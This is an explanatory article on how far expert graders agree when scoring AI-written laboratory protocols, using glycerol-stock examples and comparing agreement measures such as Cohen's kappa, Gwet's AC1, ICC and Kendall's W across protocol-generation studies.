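# Agreement between expert graders scoring AI-generated experimental plans

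## What experts are asked to judge, and why they can differ

Agreement between expert graders is the extent to which scientists who read the same experimental plan give it the same score. Researchers in medicine, psychology and education have long studied agreement on diagnoses and exam marks. It matters for AI because language models now write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for a procedure) and wider plans that also state aims, controls and analysis. These texts have no answer key, so someone who knows the work has to read and judge them. A grader is an expert who reads a plan and scores it, and a reviewer is an expert who decides, sometimes alone, whether a laboratory may run it.

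Usually, a scientist types an aim in ordinary language, a model drafts a protocol, a person reads the draft, and people or robots carry it out. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system that handles every step from the stated aim through a protocol and a detailed procedure to robot code and real experiments.

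Systems differ in how much a person has to approve. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic cell-culture laboratory where a person must approve every model-written protocol before it goes to the bench. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026), which was tested in simulated laboratories, can read data freely but needs the user's explicit consent for any action that changes something. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an expert approves the limits of a whole series of instrument runs only once, and the agent then picks and submits the measurements. In a trial, that agent submitted 13 samples over almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher.

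### Correct, complete, feasible

Rubrics, the written lists of criteria that graders apply, differ in their headings and points, but three criteria cover most of what matters to someone about to run the plan. A plan is correct if its steps and values are right, complete if nothing needed is missing, and feasible if the available people and equipment could carry it out.

The glycerol stock is a harmless example. Biologists keep bacteria for years by freezing them in glycerol, which protects the cell membranes. Making a glycerol stock was one of the tasks for which GPT-4 wrote a protocol in *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023). In the standard recipe, given in Addgene's *Creating Bacterial Glycerol Stocks for Long-term Storage of Plasmids*, the technician mixes 500 microlitres of overnight culture with 500 microlitres of 50% glycerol in a screw-top tube, which makes a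 25% glycerol mixture, and freezes it at −80 °C.

The protocol would be incorrect if the −80 were changed to −20, because Provost & Wallert Research's *Bacterial Glycerol Stock Protocol* allows only −80 °C. It would be incomplete if the "50%" were deleted. GPT-4's draft came close to that, since the instruction itself has only "glycerol" and the 50% is in a comment beside it, which a person would read but a machine running the code would skip. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a clearer omission in one of their agent's 35 runs, where the protocol mixed colours without first fetching a beaker.

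Feasibility depends on the laboratory as well as the text. A school without a −80 °C freezer could not carry out Addgene's protocol, even though the text is correct and complete. ProtoPilot can ask its user whether the materials are available and whether the instruments can perform the operations, but a grader who sees only the text has to assume what materials and equipment the laboratory has.

The criteria also overlap. If the plan omits the concentration of the glycerol and the technician uses pure glycerol, the mixture ends up at 50% instead of 25%. One grader will record a missing detail and another a wrong value. If the rubric scores these separately, the graders' scores will differ even though both saw the same flaw.

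Graders also have no single correct protocol to mark against. To freeze bacteria in glycerol, San José State University has its staff add one part of 60% glycerol to three parts of culture, for a final concentration of 15%, and freeze the tube in liquid nitrogen. Hebrew University's *Bacterial Glycerol Stocks* uses equal volumes of culture and 80% glycerol, for a final 40%. It lists the cells as being at their best for four to six months, while Addgene promises many years. Addgene also acknowledges that nobody knows the best concentration and that most laboratories use between 15 and 25%. Competent laboratories use different recipes, and a grader trained in one might well question another's.

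### Three ways to disagree about a tube of bacteria

Suppose a model drafts a plan to mix half a millilitre of overnight culture with half a millilitre of sterile glycerol solution in a snap-top tube and store it at −80 °C. One experienced microbiologist passes the plan and another fails it.

Two graders may differ because one knows something the other does not. For example, Addgene warns that snap-top tubes can open unexpectedly at −80 °C, but a grader who has never lost a stock that way may approve a plan that uses them. This is an understandable mistake, and a colleague could easily correct it. Even an experienced grader could make it, since Hebrew University's protocol puts the culture in an Eppendorf tube, which usually has a snap lid.

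Experts can also differ because they have different readers in mind. The mixing step in the Provost & Wallert Research recipe calls for "sterile glycerol solution" without giving a strength, which is enough where everyone uses the same bottle. The Galloway Lab's *Glycerol Stocking* has members label each vial with a "pKG#" and print the labels through an app on the group's Slack, which is clear to them but not to an outsider. A robot needs even more detail because it can't fill gaps. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on checking protocols for liquid-handling robots, calls these robots "biologically blind" because they execute whatever code they get, with no awareness of what the experiment is for. When Qiu and colleagues turned the instruction "Medium is changed every other day" into robot commands, it became separate operations to remove the old medium, add new medium from a particular bottle and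 put the dish back in the incubator. The volume to transfer stayed blank because the protocol didn't specify it.

So a grader who imagines a colleague following our draft calls it complete, while one who imagines a new student or a robot calls it incomplete. Each is right for the reader they imagined, so unless they were told who would carry out the protocol, it is hard to say that either made an error.

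The remaining possibility is that the graders set the pass mark differently. Suppose the draft specifies 80% glycerol, and both graders know the literature and assume the same reader. Both think the final concentration of 40% is higher than usual but will probably work. One passes the draft for that reason, while the other fails it because the tube might hold the only copy of a strain and the usual recipe requires nothing extra. More facts about bacteria won't settle this, because the graders disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Telling them what the tube is for might or might not lead them to agree.

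Of these, only the missing fact is plainly an error by someone. A low agreement figure can reflect any mixture of the three, so it is hard to interpret and is not an error rate.

The best available hint about which source of disagreement dominates comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a dataset in which physicians marked whether AI answers to health questions met a stated criterion. HealthBench's creators had attributed disagreement to many causes, including specialisation, interpretation of instructions and risk tolerance, which correspond fairly well to facts, assumptions and pass marks. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Habitual leniency or severity explained little of this disagreement, as which physician did the marking accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks.

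Missing information had a larger effect. A separate group of physicians had reviewed a subset of the questions for missing context or ambiguous phrasing. Graders disagreed 28.0% of the time on questions with these problems, against 13.2% on questions without them. Where medicine had no settled answer, the figure was 13.4%, almost the same as for the questions without problems. Graders seem to disagree more when they have to supply missing information themselves, which looks much like the imagined-reader problem.

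The information tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to particular cases, for reasons Borgohain and Mariathas could not identify. Physicians also disagreed mostly on borderline answers, as one would expect if pass marks matter, but part of that pattern is arithmetic, because the measure of quality came from the same marks. No physician graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell a lasting difference of opinion from a passing mood. Disagreement about protocols may also follow a different pattern from disagreement about health advice. Still, telling graders who will run the plan, where, and what is at stake takes little effort and is worth trying, though a good deal of disagreement is likely to remain.

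### Agreement, reliability, accuracy

Even researchers use the words "agreement" and "reliability" loosely. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) cites a systematic review that found the two confused in research on fetal heart-rate monitoring. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Agreement is the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability is the variation between the things being measured, divided by the total variation in the measurements. For experimental plans, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the plans rather than from the graders or chance.

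A small invented case shows the difference. One grader gives three plans 9, 7 and 4 out of ten, and a second grader gives the same plans 7, 5 and 2. They never once give the same score, so exact agreement is zero. But they put the plans in the same order with the same gaps, and by a common calculation about three quarters of the variation comes from the plans, with the rest due to the second grader's severity. (Several coefficients are in use, and they do not all treat severity alike.)

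Accuracy, unlike agreement, is how often a judgement matches the truth about the plan. For example, suppose two graders judge ten drafts of a plan for making a glycerol stock. Two drafts store the tubes at −20 °C and are defective, meaning that they contain an error serious enough that nobody should run them as written. The other eight are fine, including two that use 80% glycerol. Both graders learned the technique from the same teacher, who distrusted strong glycerol and never mentioned the freezer. They fail the two drafts with 80% glycerol and pass the rest, so they agree on all ten drafts but are wrong about four.

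The two graders' verdicts match on all ten drafts, so agreement is perfect. Reliability is also perfect, because all the variation in the verdicts comes from the drafts. But four of the ten verdicts are wrong, and both defective plans pass. A third expert from the same laboratory would very likely have agreed with them.

If two graders give opposite answers to a question of fact, at least one of them must be wrong. Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this respect, because two matching answers may both be right or both be wrong. This holds only for questions of fact. When graders disagree about the intended reader or the pass mark, there may be no single correct answer until someone specifies the reader and the acceptable risk.

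### Scoring a plan and approving it

Researchers mostly collect scores to compare AI systems, and a fair amount of disagreement does little harm to such comparisons. Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of generating protocols across 47 tasks and four language models, producing 376 protocols, and experts reviewed and confirmed the scores. They note that their confidence intervals leave out the evaluators' uncertainty. If an expert scores one protocol too high and the next too low, the averages hardly change, so these errors threaten the conclusion only if they favour one system.

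Experts can agree more closely on how AI systems rank overall than on individual outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that plan experiments, two experts scored the agents' predictive reasoning. The rank correlation between the experts was 0.940 for the AI models' average scores, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order, and 0.651 for single pieces of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with protocols. Three scientists who ranked the output of seven systems agreed only moderately, but ProtoPilot still came first in about 70% of the rankings.

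A reviewer who must approve or reject a single plan for execution doesn't get this benefit. Suppose the pass mark is 6 for the graders who gave 9, 7, 4 and 7, 5, 2. Both approve the best plan and reject the worst, but only the first grader approves the middle one. Because the two experts rank the plans identically, their difference in scores is at most a nuisance for a study that ranks plans, but here it determines whether the middle plan goes ahead.

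Psychological testing has the same problem, and it requires higher reliability when a single result has consequences. The textbook chapter *Reliability* says there is no clear rule for how high reliability should be in general, but cites the Dutch institute of psychologists for a minimum of 0.90 when a decision about people depends on the score. The same reasoning applies to protocols. Labs run individual plans, so a verdict used as a safety check has to be dependable for each plan, not just on average.

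An approval can also end up being applied to a plan slightly different from the one the expert reviewed. In Liu and colleagues' chemistry trial, the expert approved a limit of 20 injections into the instrument. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved series, so the change, which caused no harm, went straight into the record without going through the approval procedure.

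The consequences of a mistake also differ. A mistaken score adds some noise to a comparison, while a mistaken approval can waste a month's material or, with more dangerous organisms than these, hurt someone. A mistaken refusal delays work that was sound.

In the example of the snap-top tube and the unlabelled glycerol strength, one qualified reviewer has approved the draft, and the tubes are on their way to the freezer. An equally qualified reviewer, who wasn't asked, might have rejected it for any of the reasons above. It is therefore unclear what the first approval shows about the draft.

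## How agreement is measured, and why the measures conflict

Agreement between two reviewers can't be measured from a single case. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, read the same 1,000 model-written plans without conferring, and each approves or refuses every plan. These figures are made up, but refusals would probably be rarer than approvals wherever most plans are sound.

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
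|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 745 | 105 | 850 |
| A refuses | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

### Four figures from one table

The reviewers gave the same verdict on 745 + 45 = 790 of the 1,000 plans, so their percent agreement is 79%. A hypothetical reviewer C who approved every plan without reading any would agree with A on the 850 plans that A approved. That is 85% agreement, higher than the 79% between A and B. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, that percent agreement can overstate reliability in this way when one category dominates.

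The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It starts from the agreement that A and B would reach if each still refused 15% of the plans but picked them by lot. They would both approve 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of plans and both refuse 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so luck alone would make them agree on 74.5%. (The resemblance to the 745 joint approvals is a coincidence.) Kappa is the agreement beyond luck, divided by the most that was available:

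κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.79 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.18

Agreement between A and B is below 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gwet's AC1 has the same formula but a different estimate of luck. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that reviewers toss a coin only over the plans they are unsure about. Nobody can see which plans those were, so he estimated their share from how evenly the verdicts split, a step that Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, set out in their critique of the measure. In this case the estimate is 4 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 51% of plans. Coin tosses match half the time, so luck accounts for agreement on 25.5% of plans:

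AC1 = (0.79 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255) = 0.72

Specific agreement is simpler and gives a separate figure for each verdict. A and B both refused 45 plans, which accounts for 90 of the 300 refusals they made between them, so specific agreement on refusals is 2 × 45 / 300 = 0.30. This means that if A refuses a plan, there is a 30% chance that B refused it too. Specific agreement on approvals is 2 × 745 / 1,700 = 0.88.

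So the same thousand pairs of verdicts give 0.79, 0.18, 0.72 and 0.30, all of them correctly calculated.

### Why rare refusals pull kappa and AC1 apart

Kappa and AC1 differ only in how much agreement they subtract as due to chance, which is 74.5% for kappa and 25.5% for AC1. Vach and Gerke explain that these add up to 100% because, when both reviewers refuse at the same rate, the chance term in Gwet's AC1 equals the probability that two reviewers choosing at random at that rate would disagree. As refusals become rarer, chance agreement rises and chance disagreement falls, so for a fixed percent agreement kappa goes down and AC1 goes up.

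If A and B each refused 500 plans instead of 150 and still disagreed on 210, both coefficients would be 0.58. Gwet's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives an example in which two raters use their categories about equally often, and kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50. The measures therefore differ mostly when some categories are used much more often than others, as will usually happen in safety review.

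It helps to keep A's 150 refusals fixed and change what the other reviewer does.

| The other reviewer | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves everything unread | 85% | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| refuses 150 plans, none of them A's | 70% | −0.18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| refuses 150 plans by lot | 74.5% | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| refuses 150 plans, 45 of them A's | 79% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
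| refuses the same 150 plans as A | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If two reviewers each refuse 15% of plans and never refuse the same one, they agree on 70% of plans, the minimum possible at those refusal rates, and AC1 is still 0.60. For the reviewer who reads nothing, AC1 is 0.83, higher than for B. Vach and Gerke give a similar example, in which two raters each use the same label 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

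Gwet still has a serious objection to kappa. Its estimate of chance agreement is a probability of agreement only if the two raters score independently of what they are rating, which competent raters don't do. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses co-written by Gwet, adds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's estimate can reach 1. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also favour AC1, after three evaluators judged the quality of 57 clinical trials. These critics attribute a low kappa alongside high percent agreement to a defect in kappa, and call the combination the kappa paradox.

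Kappa can be unstable in small samples. If two reviewers read 20 plans and each rejects one, kappa is 1 when they reject the same plan and −0.05 when they reject different ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected coefficients because, when almost every verdict is "no", a low coefficient may reflect that imbalance rather than inconsistent judging.

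But a kappa of zero can also reflect a real lack of evidence about a grader. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on AI harms, kappa fell to 0.000 on some samples because one of the two annotators had given every item the common label. Percent agreement and AC1 stayed high. That annotator may have been right every time, but the labels don't show whether he or she could have spotted an exception. The same is true of reviewer C, and whether a reviewer can spot exceptions is the most important thing to know in a safety check.

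A safety check has an effect only when a reviewer refuses a plan, because every plan would otherwise go ahead. A and B refused 255 plans between them, but both refused only 45 of those. If the laboratory employs only A, 105 plans that B would have refused go ahead, and if it employs only B, a different 105 do. The verdicts alone can't establish how many of those plans were defective and so deserved refusal. Still, agreement on refusals comes closest to measuring the part of the job that matters, and the 88% agreement on approvals can easily hide how low it is.

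Radiology is similar, because most images do not show any given finding. *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reported specific agreement of 0.97 on the absence of a finding and 0.25 on its presence. The readers would have seemed nearly interchangeable to anyone who saw only a figure for overall agreement.

### Scientists judging criticisms of published research

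The measures conflict in the same way when real experts judge scientific material. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. This task is similar to grading experimental plans, in that a specialist reads a technical text and decides whether a particular statement about it is right.

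For each criticism, the scientist decided whether its main point was correct and clear. If it was, the scientist rated its significance on a three-level scale. If the criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist then decided whether the evidence for it was sufficient. A second scientist independently judged the criticisms of 27 papers, so 908 criticisms received two judgements.

| Judgement | Criticisms with two judgements | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
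|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Sufficiency of evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists agreed least on significance when agreement is measured by AC1, but least on evidence when it is measured by kappa. Kappa is also slightly higher for significance than for correctness. Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main corrected measure because most criticisms were correct and well supported. Based on AC1, they describe agreement on correctness and evidence as almost perfect.

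Specific agreement on the rare verdict, "not correct", can be calculated from the published counts. The scientists rated significance only for criticisms they had accepted as correct, so both accepted the 743 criticisms that have two significance ratings. They agreed on 779 of the 908 criticisms (85.8%), which means both rejected 36 and they split on 129. These counts reproduce the published kappa and AC1. Specific agreement on "not correct" is therefore 2 × 36 / (2 × 36 + 129), or 0.36, meaning that when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it about 36% of the time.

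The same calculation gives 0.20 for human-written criticisms and 0.54 for AI-written ones. AC1 is almost the same for both, at 0.81 and 0.84, but kappa is 0.12 for the human criticisms and 0.47 for the AI ones. The scientists seem to have agreed more often on which AI criticisms were wrong than on which human ones were, though the counts are small, since both rejected only 11 human criticisms and 25 AI ones. Kim and colleagues held no training or calibration session beforehand, so a short discussion of what "correct" meant might have removed some of the disagreement.

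### From verdicts to scores

When graders give points instead of a verdict, as they often do, the size of a disagreement also matters. The two graders who gave three plans 9, 7, 4 and 7, 5, 2 out of ten differed by only two points on each plan. Ordinary kappa counts these small differences as complete disagreements and comes out at −0.13.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close but not equal. With linear weights, a gap of two points counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average weighted disagreement to the average expected if the scores were paired at random. For the three plans, the linear version is 1 − 2/2.9 = 0.31 and the quadratic version is 1 − 4/12.4 = 0.68. Because the choice of weights can change the result this much, a reported weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless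 the paper names them.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The expected disagreement is calculated from all the graders' scores pooled together. Alpha's advantage, as James explains, is that it works for labels, ranks or points, with any number of graders, even when some graders skipped a plan. With squared differences, alpha for the three plans is also 0.68.

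If graders rank plans instead of scoring them, the usual measure is Kendall's W. For *m* graders and *n* plans without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is obtained by adding up each plan's ranks, taking the distance of each total from the average total, and summing the squares. Our two graders put the plans in the same order. The rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, S is 8, and W is 1, its maximum. W ignores severity altogether, since a grader who fails every plan can still rank them perfectly. It also starts from a flattering baseline. Three graders who rank at random will average a W of about 0.33, so a W of 0.4 from three graders is close to nothing.

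The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the standard estimate of the reliability of scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from differences between the plans. James sorts its versions by two choices. One is whether a grader's general severity counts as error. It counts if the graders stand in for others who might have done the job, and the ICC for the three plans is then 0.76. If only these graders are of interest and only their consistency matters, severity is not counted as error and the ICC is 1.

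| Measure applied to the same six scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.13 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.31 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.68 |
| ICC, severity counted as error | 0.76 |
| ICC, severity ignored | 1.00 |
| Kendall's W | 1.00 |

When plans must meet a pass mark, the relevant versions of these measures are those that count differences in reviewers' severity as error, because a severe reviewer rejects plans that a lenient one would approve.

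The other choice James describes is whether the ICC refers to one grader's score or to the average of several. The average is always more reliable when graders agree at all. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), in which annotators graded answers from 0 to 4, reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade, below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable. The ICC for the panel's average was 0.802, which is good by a common guideline. Both figures are legitimate, but only the single-annotator figure applies to a decision that one person makes.

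Researchers sometimes conclude that a low coefficient reflects a flaw in the measure. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), three experts answered each question about 24 papers on a virus that may contribute to breast cancer. At least two of the three agreed on 310 of 336 multiple-choice questions, or 92%, but alpha was 0.34. The researchers judged that, with only three raters, a single differing answer moved alpha too much and hid the broader pattern. They replaced it with their own measures, such as the share of matching pairs of answers to each question.

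Their complaint is partly justified, and a dominant answer may also have lowered alpha, as it lowers kappa. But "at least two of three" is a very low bar. Three people will always meet it on a question with two options, and three people choosing blindly among four options would meet it 62.5% of the time. The 92% figure also counts a question as consensus when one expert dissents, even though two of the three possible pairs then disagree. The share of matching pairs reflects those disagreements, but it doesn't correct for chance. So the 0.34 is probably less misleading than the researchers supposed, at least as a description of what happens when a single expert answers.

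### What a reliability of 0.35 means for one plan

An ICC says nothing directly about how far off a single score might be. For that there is the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between one grader's score and the average that a very large panel would give the same plan. Take, for illustration, scores out of ten with a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 2 points and an ICC of 0.35 for one grader. Then

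standard error = SD × √(1 − ICC) = 2 × √0.65 = 1.6 points

If the pass mark is 6 and errors follow a bell curve, a plan that the large panel would give an average of 7 has about a 27% chance of failing with a single grader. Two graders would disagree about whether it passes in about 39% of cases. A plan that the panel would give an average of 5 has the same 27% chance of passing with a single grader.

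A laboratory has the harder task of inferring a plan's quality from one score. Suppose plans average 5, and a grader gives this one a 7. Part of that high score is probably luck, so the standard adjustment multiplies its distance from the average by the reliability, giving 5 + 0.35 × (7 − 5) = 5.7. This best estimate is below the pass mark of 6, although the grader's score was above it. On the same bell-curve assumption, the chance that the panel would have failed the plan is about 62%.

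The ICC also depends on which plans are graded. If adding very poor plans raises the SD from 2 points to 3, the same graders, making errors of the same size, reach an ICC of 0.71 instead of 0.35, even though they are no better at judging plans near the pass mark. The standard error stays at 1.6 points, so it is more useful for deciding on a single plan. A study that publishes an ICC should also publish the SD so that readers can calculate the standard error.

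Averaging several graders does reduce the error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* graders from the reliability of one:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

| Graders averaged | Reliability | Standard error (points) | Chance that a plan worth 7 scores below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 14% |
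| 4 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 4% |

Adding a second grader raises reliability more than adding any later one. A laboratory would need 17 graders per plan to reach a reliability of 0.90, which would be too expensive to be practical. Making each grader more reliable, with clearer criteria or a fuller description of who will run the plan, may well be cheaper.

All of this assumes that the graders' errors are independent. The two microbiologists made the same mistakes because they had the same teacher, who distrusted strong glycerol and never mentioned the freezer. Averaging the scores of eight of his students wouldn't remove those mistakes, because all eight would share them. The ICC can't detect a shared error either, because when every grader marks a plan down for the same bad reason, the calculation attributes the low marks to the plan. Graders from one laboratory may therefore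 look more reliable than graders from several without being more accurate.

### "Fair", "substantial", "almost perfect"

Researchers usually describe the coefficients they publish with an adjective, such as "moderate" or "substantial". Most of these labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), who called a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They offered no evidence for the boundaries and described them as "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent terms for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans.

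Other statisticians set different cutoffs. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, another chapter from Gwet's handbook, compares three scales. A kappa of 0.30 is fair on the Landis and Koch scale and on Altman's, but poor on Fleiss's. A kappa of 0.78 is substantial on the Landis and Koch scale, good on Altman's and excellent on Fleiss's.

The labels are even less informative when researchers apply them to AC1. A and B would have "slight" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, three raters made 1,170 decisions about whether patients had a valid reason for a catheter. Kappa was 0.611 and AC1 was 0.886, so the same decisions showed "substantial" agreement by one measure and "almost perfect" agreement by the other. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the Landis and Koch labels for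 AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. That advice applies to the "almost perfect" agreement on correctness in the *Nature*-family study, where the scientists' agreement on what was incorrect was 0.36.

The adjectives also don't depend on sample size. Gwet calculates that when two raters sort ten subjects into two categories, a coefficient of 0.50, "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For A and B's 1,000 plans, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.18 runs from about 0.10 to 0.25. If they had read only 100 plans and disagreed in the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.41, or from "poor" to "moderate." James recommends that researchers always report such intervals.

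Even a precise coefficient with an agreed label would not show that a review process is safe. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, points out that what counts as good agreement depends on the use of the assessment, and that kappa is hard to translate into the precision of a single observation. The Landis and Koch bands are the same whether an error would misfile a diagnosis in a survey or approve a protocol that could injure a technician. Kappa also treats a disagreement the same way whichever reviewer was right, and it counts a shared mistake as agreement. A laboratory that wants a safety standard has to start from how many defective plans it can tolerate running, which the kappa bands do not specify.

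## Protocol-generation studies: one scientist's check and independent graders

To measure how often scientists agree about a model-written protocol, a study needs at least two of them to grade the same protocols independently. Few studies of protocol generation have done this. Some used a single grader or had experts review existing scores, and those with independent graders were mainly meant to rank AI systems. On the evidence so far, experts agree fairly well about which system is better but rather poorly about individual plans.

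### One scientist, a hundred protocols

O'Donoghue and colleagues built BioPlanner in 2023 largely to avoid expert grading, so it is not evidence that experts agree about AI-written protocols. Their reasons for avoiding it still hold. A protocol can fail because of a tiny detail, such as two steps in the wrong order, and software that counts shared words may not detect the error. A correct description of the same technique can also be one line or several paragraphs long. Judging a protocol takes expertise, and a computer usually can't run the experiment to check it.

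Their solution was to turn protocols into something like computer code. GPT-4 read a published protocol, listed commands that would be enough to carry it out, and rewrote the protocol as a sequence of those commands. A second model tried to rebuild the sequence from only the title, a short description and the list of commands. Software then checked whether the attempt used the right commands in the right order. It scored the order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the attempt into the original, then dividing by the number of steps.

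This method needs no grader, but it needs a single correct answer, which protocols rarely have. If the original has 17 steps and labels the tube just before filling it, a generated protocol that labels the tube just afterwards is two edits away and scores 0.12 instead of a perfect 0, though few biologists would care about the difference. O'Donoghue and colleagues met a similar problem when models had to pick commands from a mixed list, because a model that chose "MixSubstance" instead of "Mix" got no credit.

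A "competent laboratory scientist" checked the 100 original protocols and their converted versions line by line, judging whether the original made sense, whether its title and description told a competent colleague enough to attempt the experiment, and whether the conversion was accurate. Of the conversions, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed edits to one to three lines, and 17 needed more.

These figures describe how well GPT-4 translated protocols that people had already written, not how often protocols invented by AI are correct. The heavily edited conversions were also worse than they first appear in the results table. Edited files needed 11.8 line edits on average, and since 24 of the 41 needed three at most, the other 17 must have averaged at least 24. A typical conversion had only 17 lines, so the heavily edited ones were probably unusually long, largely rewritten, or both.

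The most common error was a number without a unit, which in most cases would not stop a competent scientist. A more lenient reader might have accepted those lines and passed more than 59 conversions, while one more concerned about unexplained buffers, which were among the more serious errors, might have passed fewer. O'Donoghue and colleagues report no second independent reading and no agreement figure, so it is impossible to tell how much the 59 reflects the quality of the conversions and how much the reader's judgment. The corrected versions then became the answer key for testing the models, so if the reader missed a mistake, every model that got that step right lost marks.

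GPT-4 also wrote two new protocols, one for growing *E. coli* overnight and freezing it in glycerol, and one for culturing *Symbiodinium*, algae that live inside corals, and examining their DNA. "A scientist" judged both accurate and detailed enough for a competent laboratory scientist to follow. The approval at least specifies a human reader, which matters because a machine would have skipped the comment that gave the glycerol concentration.

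The team ran only the glycerol protocol, because it had no *Symbiodinium*. An hour after finishing, the team thawed the cells and spread them on a plate. The cells grew, while a plate without bacteria stayed empty, and the team concluded that the protocol was correct. But laboratories make glycerol stocks to keep bacteria for months or years, and a tube wrongly stored at −20 °C would probably have passed a one-hour test too. One success is also weak evidence of the reviewer's accuracy, because a reviewer whose approvals were wrong half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result.

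### Experts who confirm a score

The evaluation of BioMARS 2.0 was larger, with 47 tasks. Qiu and colleagues compared its protocols with those from FlashRAG, an existing tool that retrieves literature for a language model, and experts reviewed and confirmed the scores on a five-part rubric. Depending on the language model, BioMARS scored 14.5 to 20.9% higher on average and did better on 40 to 44 of the tasks. The gap was widest in content accuracy, at roughly 7 to 11 points out of 30.

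Confirming a score is a different task from giving one. Suppose two experts, scoring independently, would give a protocol 5 and 8 out of ten. If both are instead shown a proposed score of 7 and change it only if it seems more than two points off, both will confirm it. Their recorded scores will agree perfectly, although their independent scores would have differed by three points and, with a pass mark of 6, one of them would have failed the protocol.

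This kind of review can still catch gross errors, and it takes much less work than having several people score 376 protocols from scratch. Qiu and colleagues may well be right about which system is better, since small scoring errors are unlikely to produce a lead on more than 40 of 47 tasks, but a consistent bias in the proposed scores could. For example, if detail raises the scores whether or not it improves the protocol, experts who correct only obvious mistakes will leave that bias in place for every protocol. Either way, the experts' confirmation doesn't measure how far they would have agreed if they had scored the protocols themselves. A reviewer who receives a plan with a model-generated assessment that it is sound may likewise correct only obvious mistakes.

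### Experts who judge separately

Jiang and colleagues used separate graders to evaluate ProtoPilot. Three wet-lab scientists each ranked the protocols seven AI systems wrote for 34 requests, without knowing which system wrote which. Kendall's W, a measure of how closely rankings match, was 0.495, which the paper calls moderate agreement.

That description is generous, since random rankings by three people already average about 0.33. W converts into the average rank correlation between two graders. If *m* is the number of graders and the published W is an average over the 34 requests, then

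average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1) = (3 × 0.495 − 1) / 2 = 0.24

At a correlation of 0.24, two of the scientists would rank any two protocols for the same request in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

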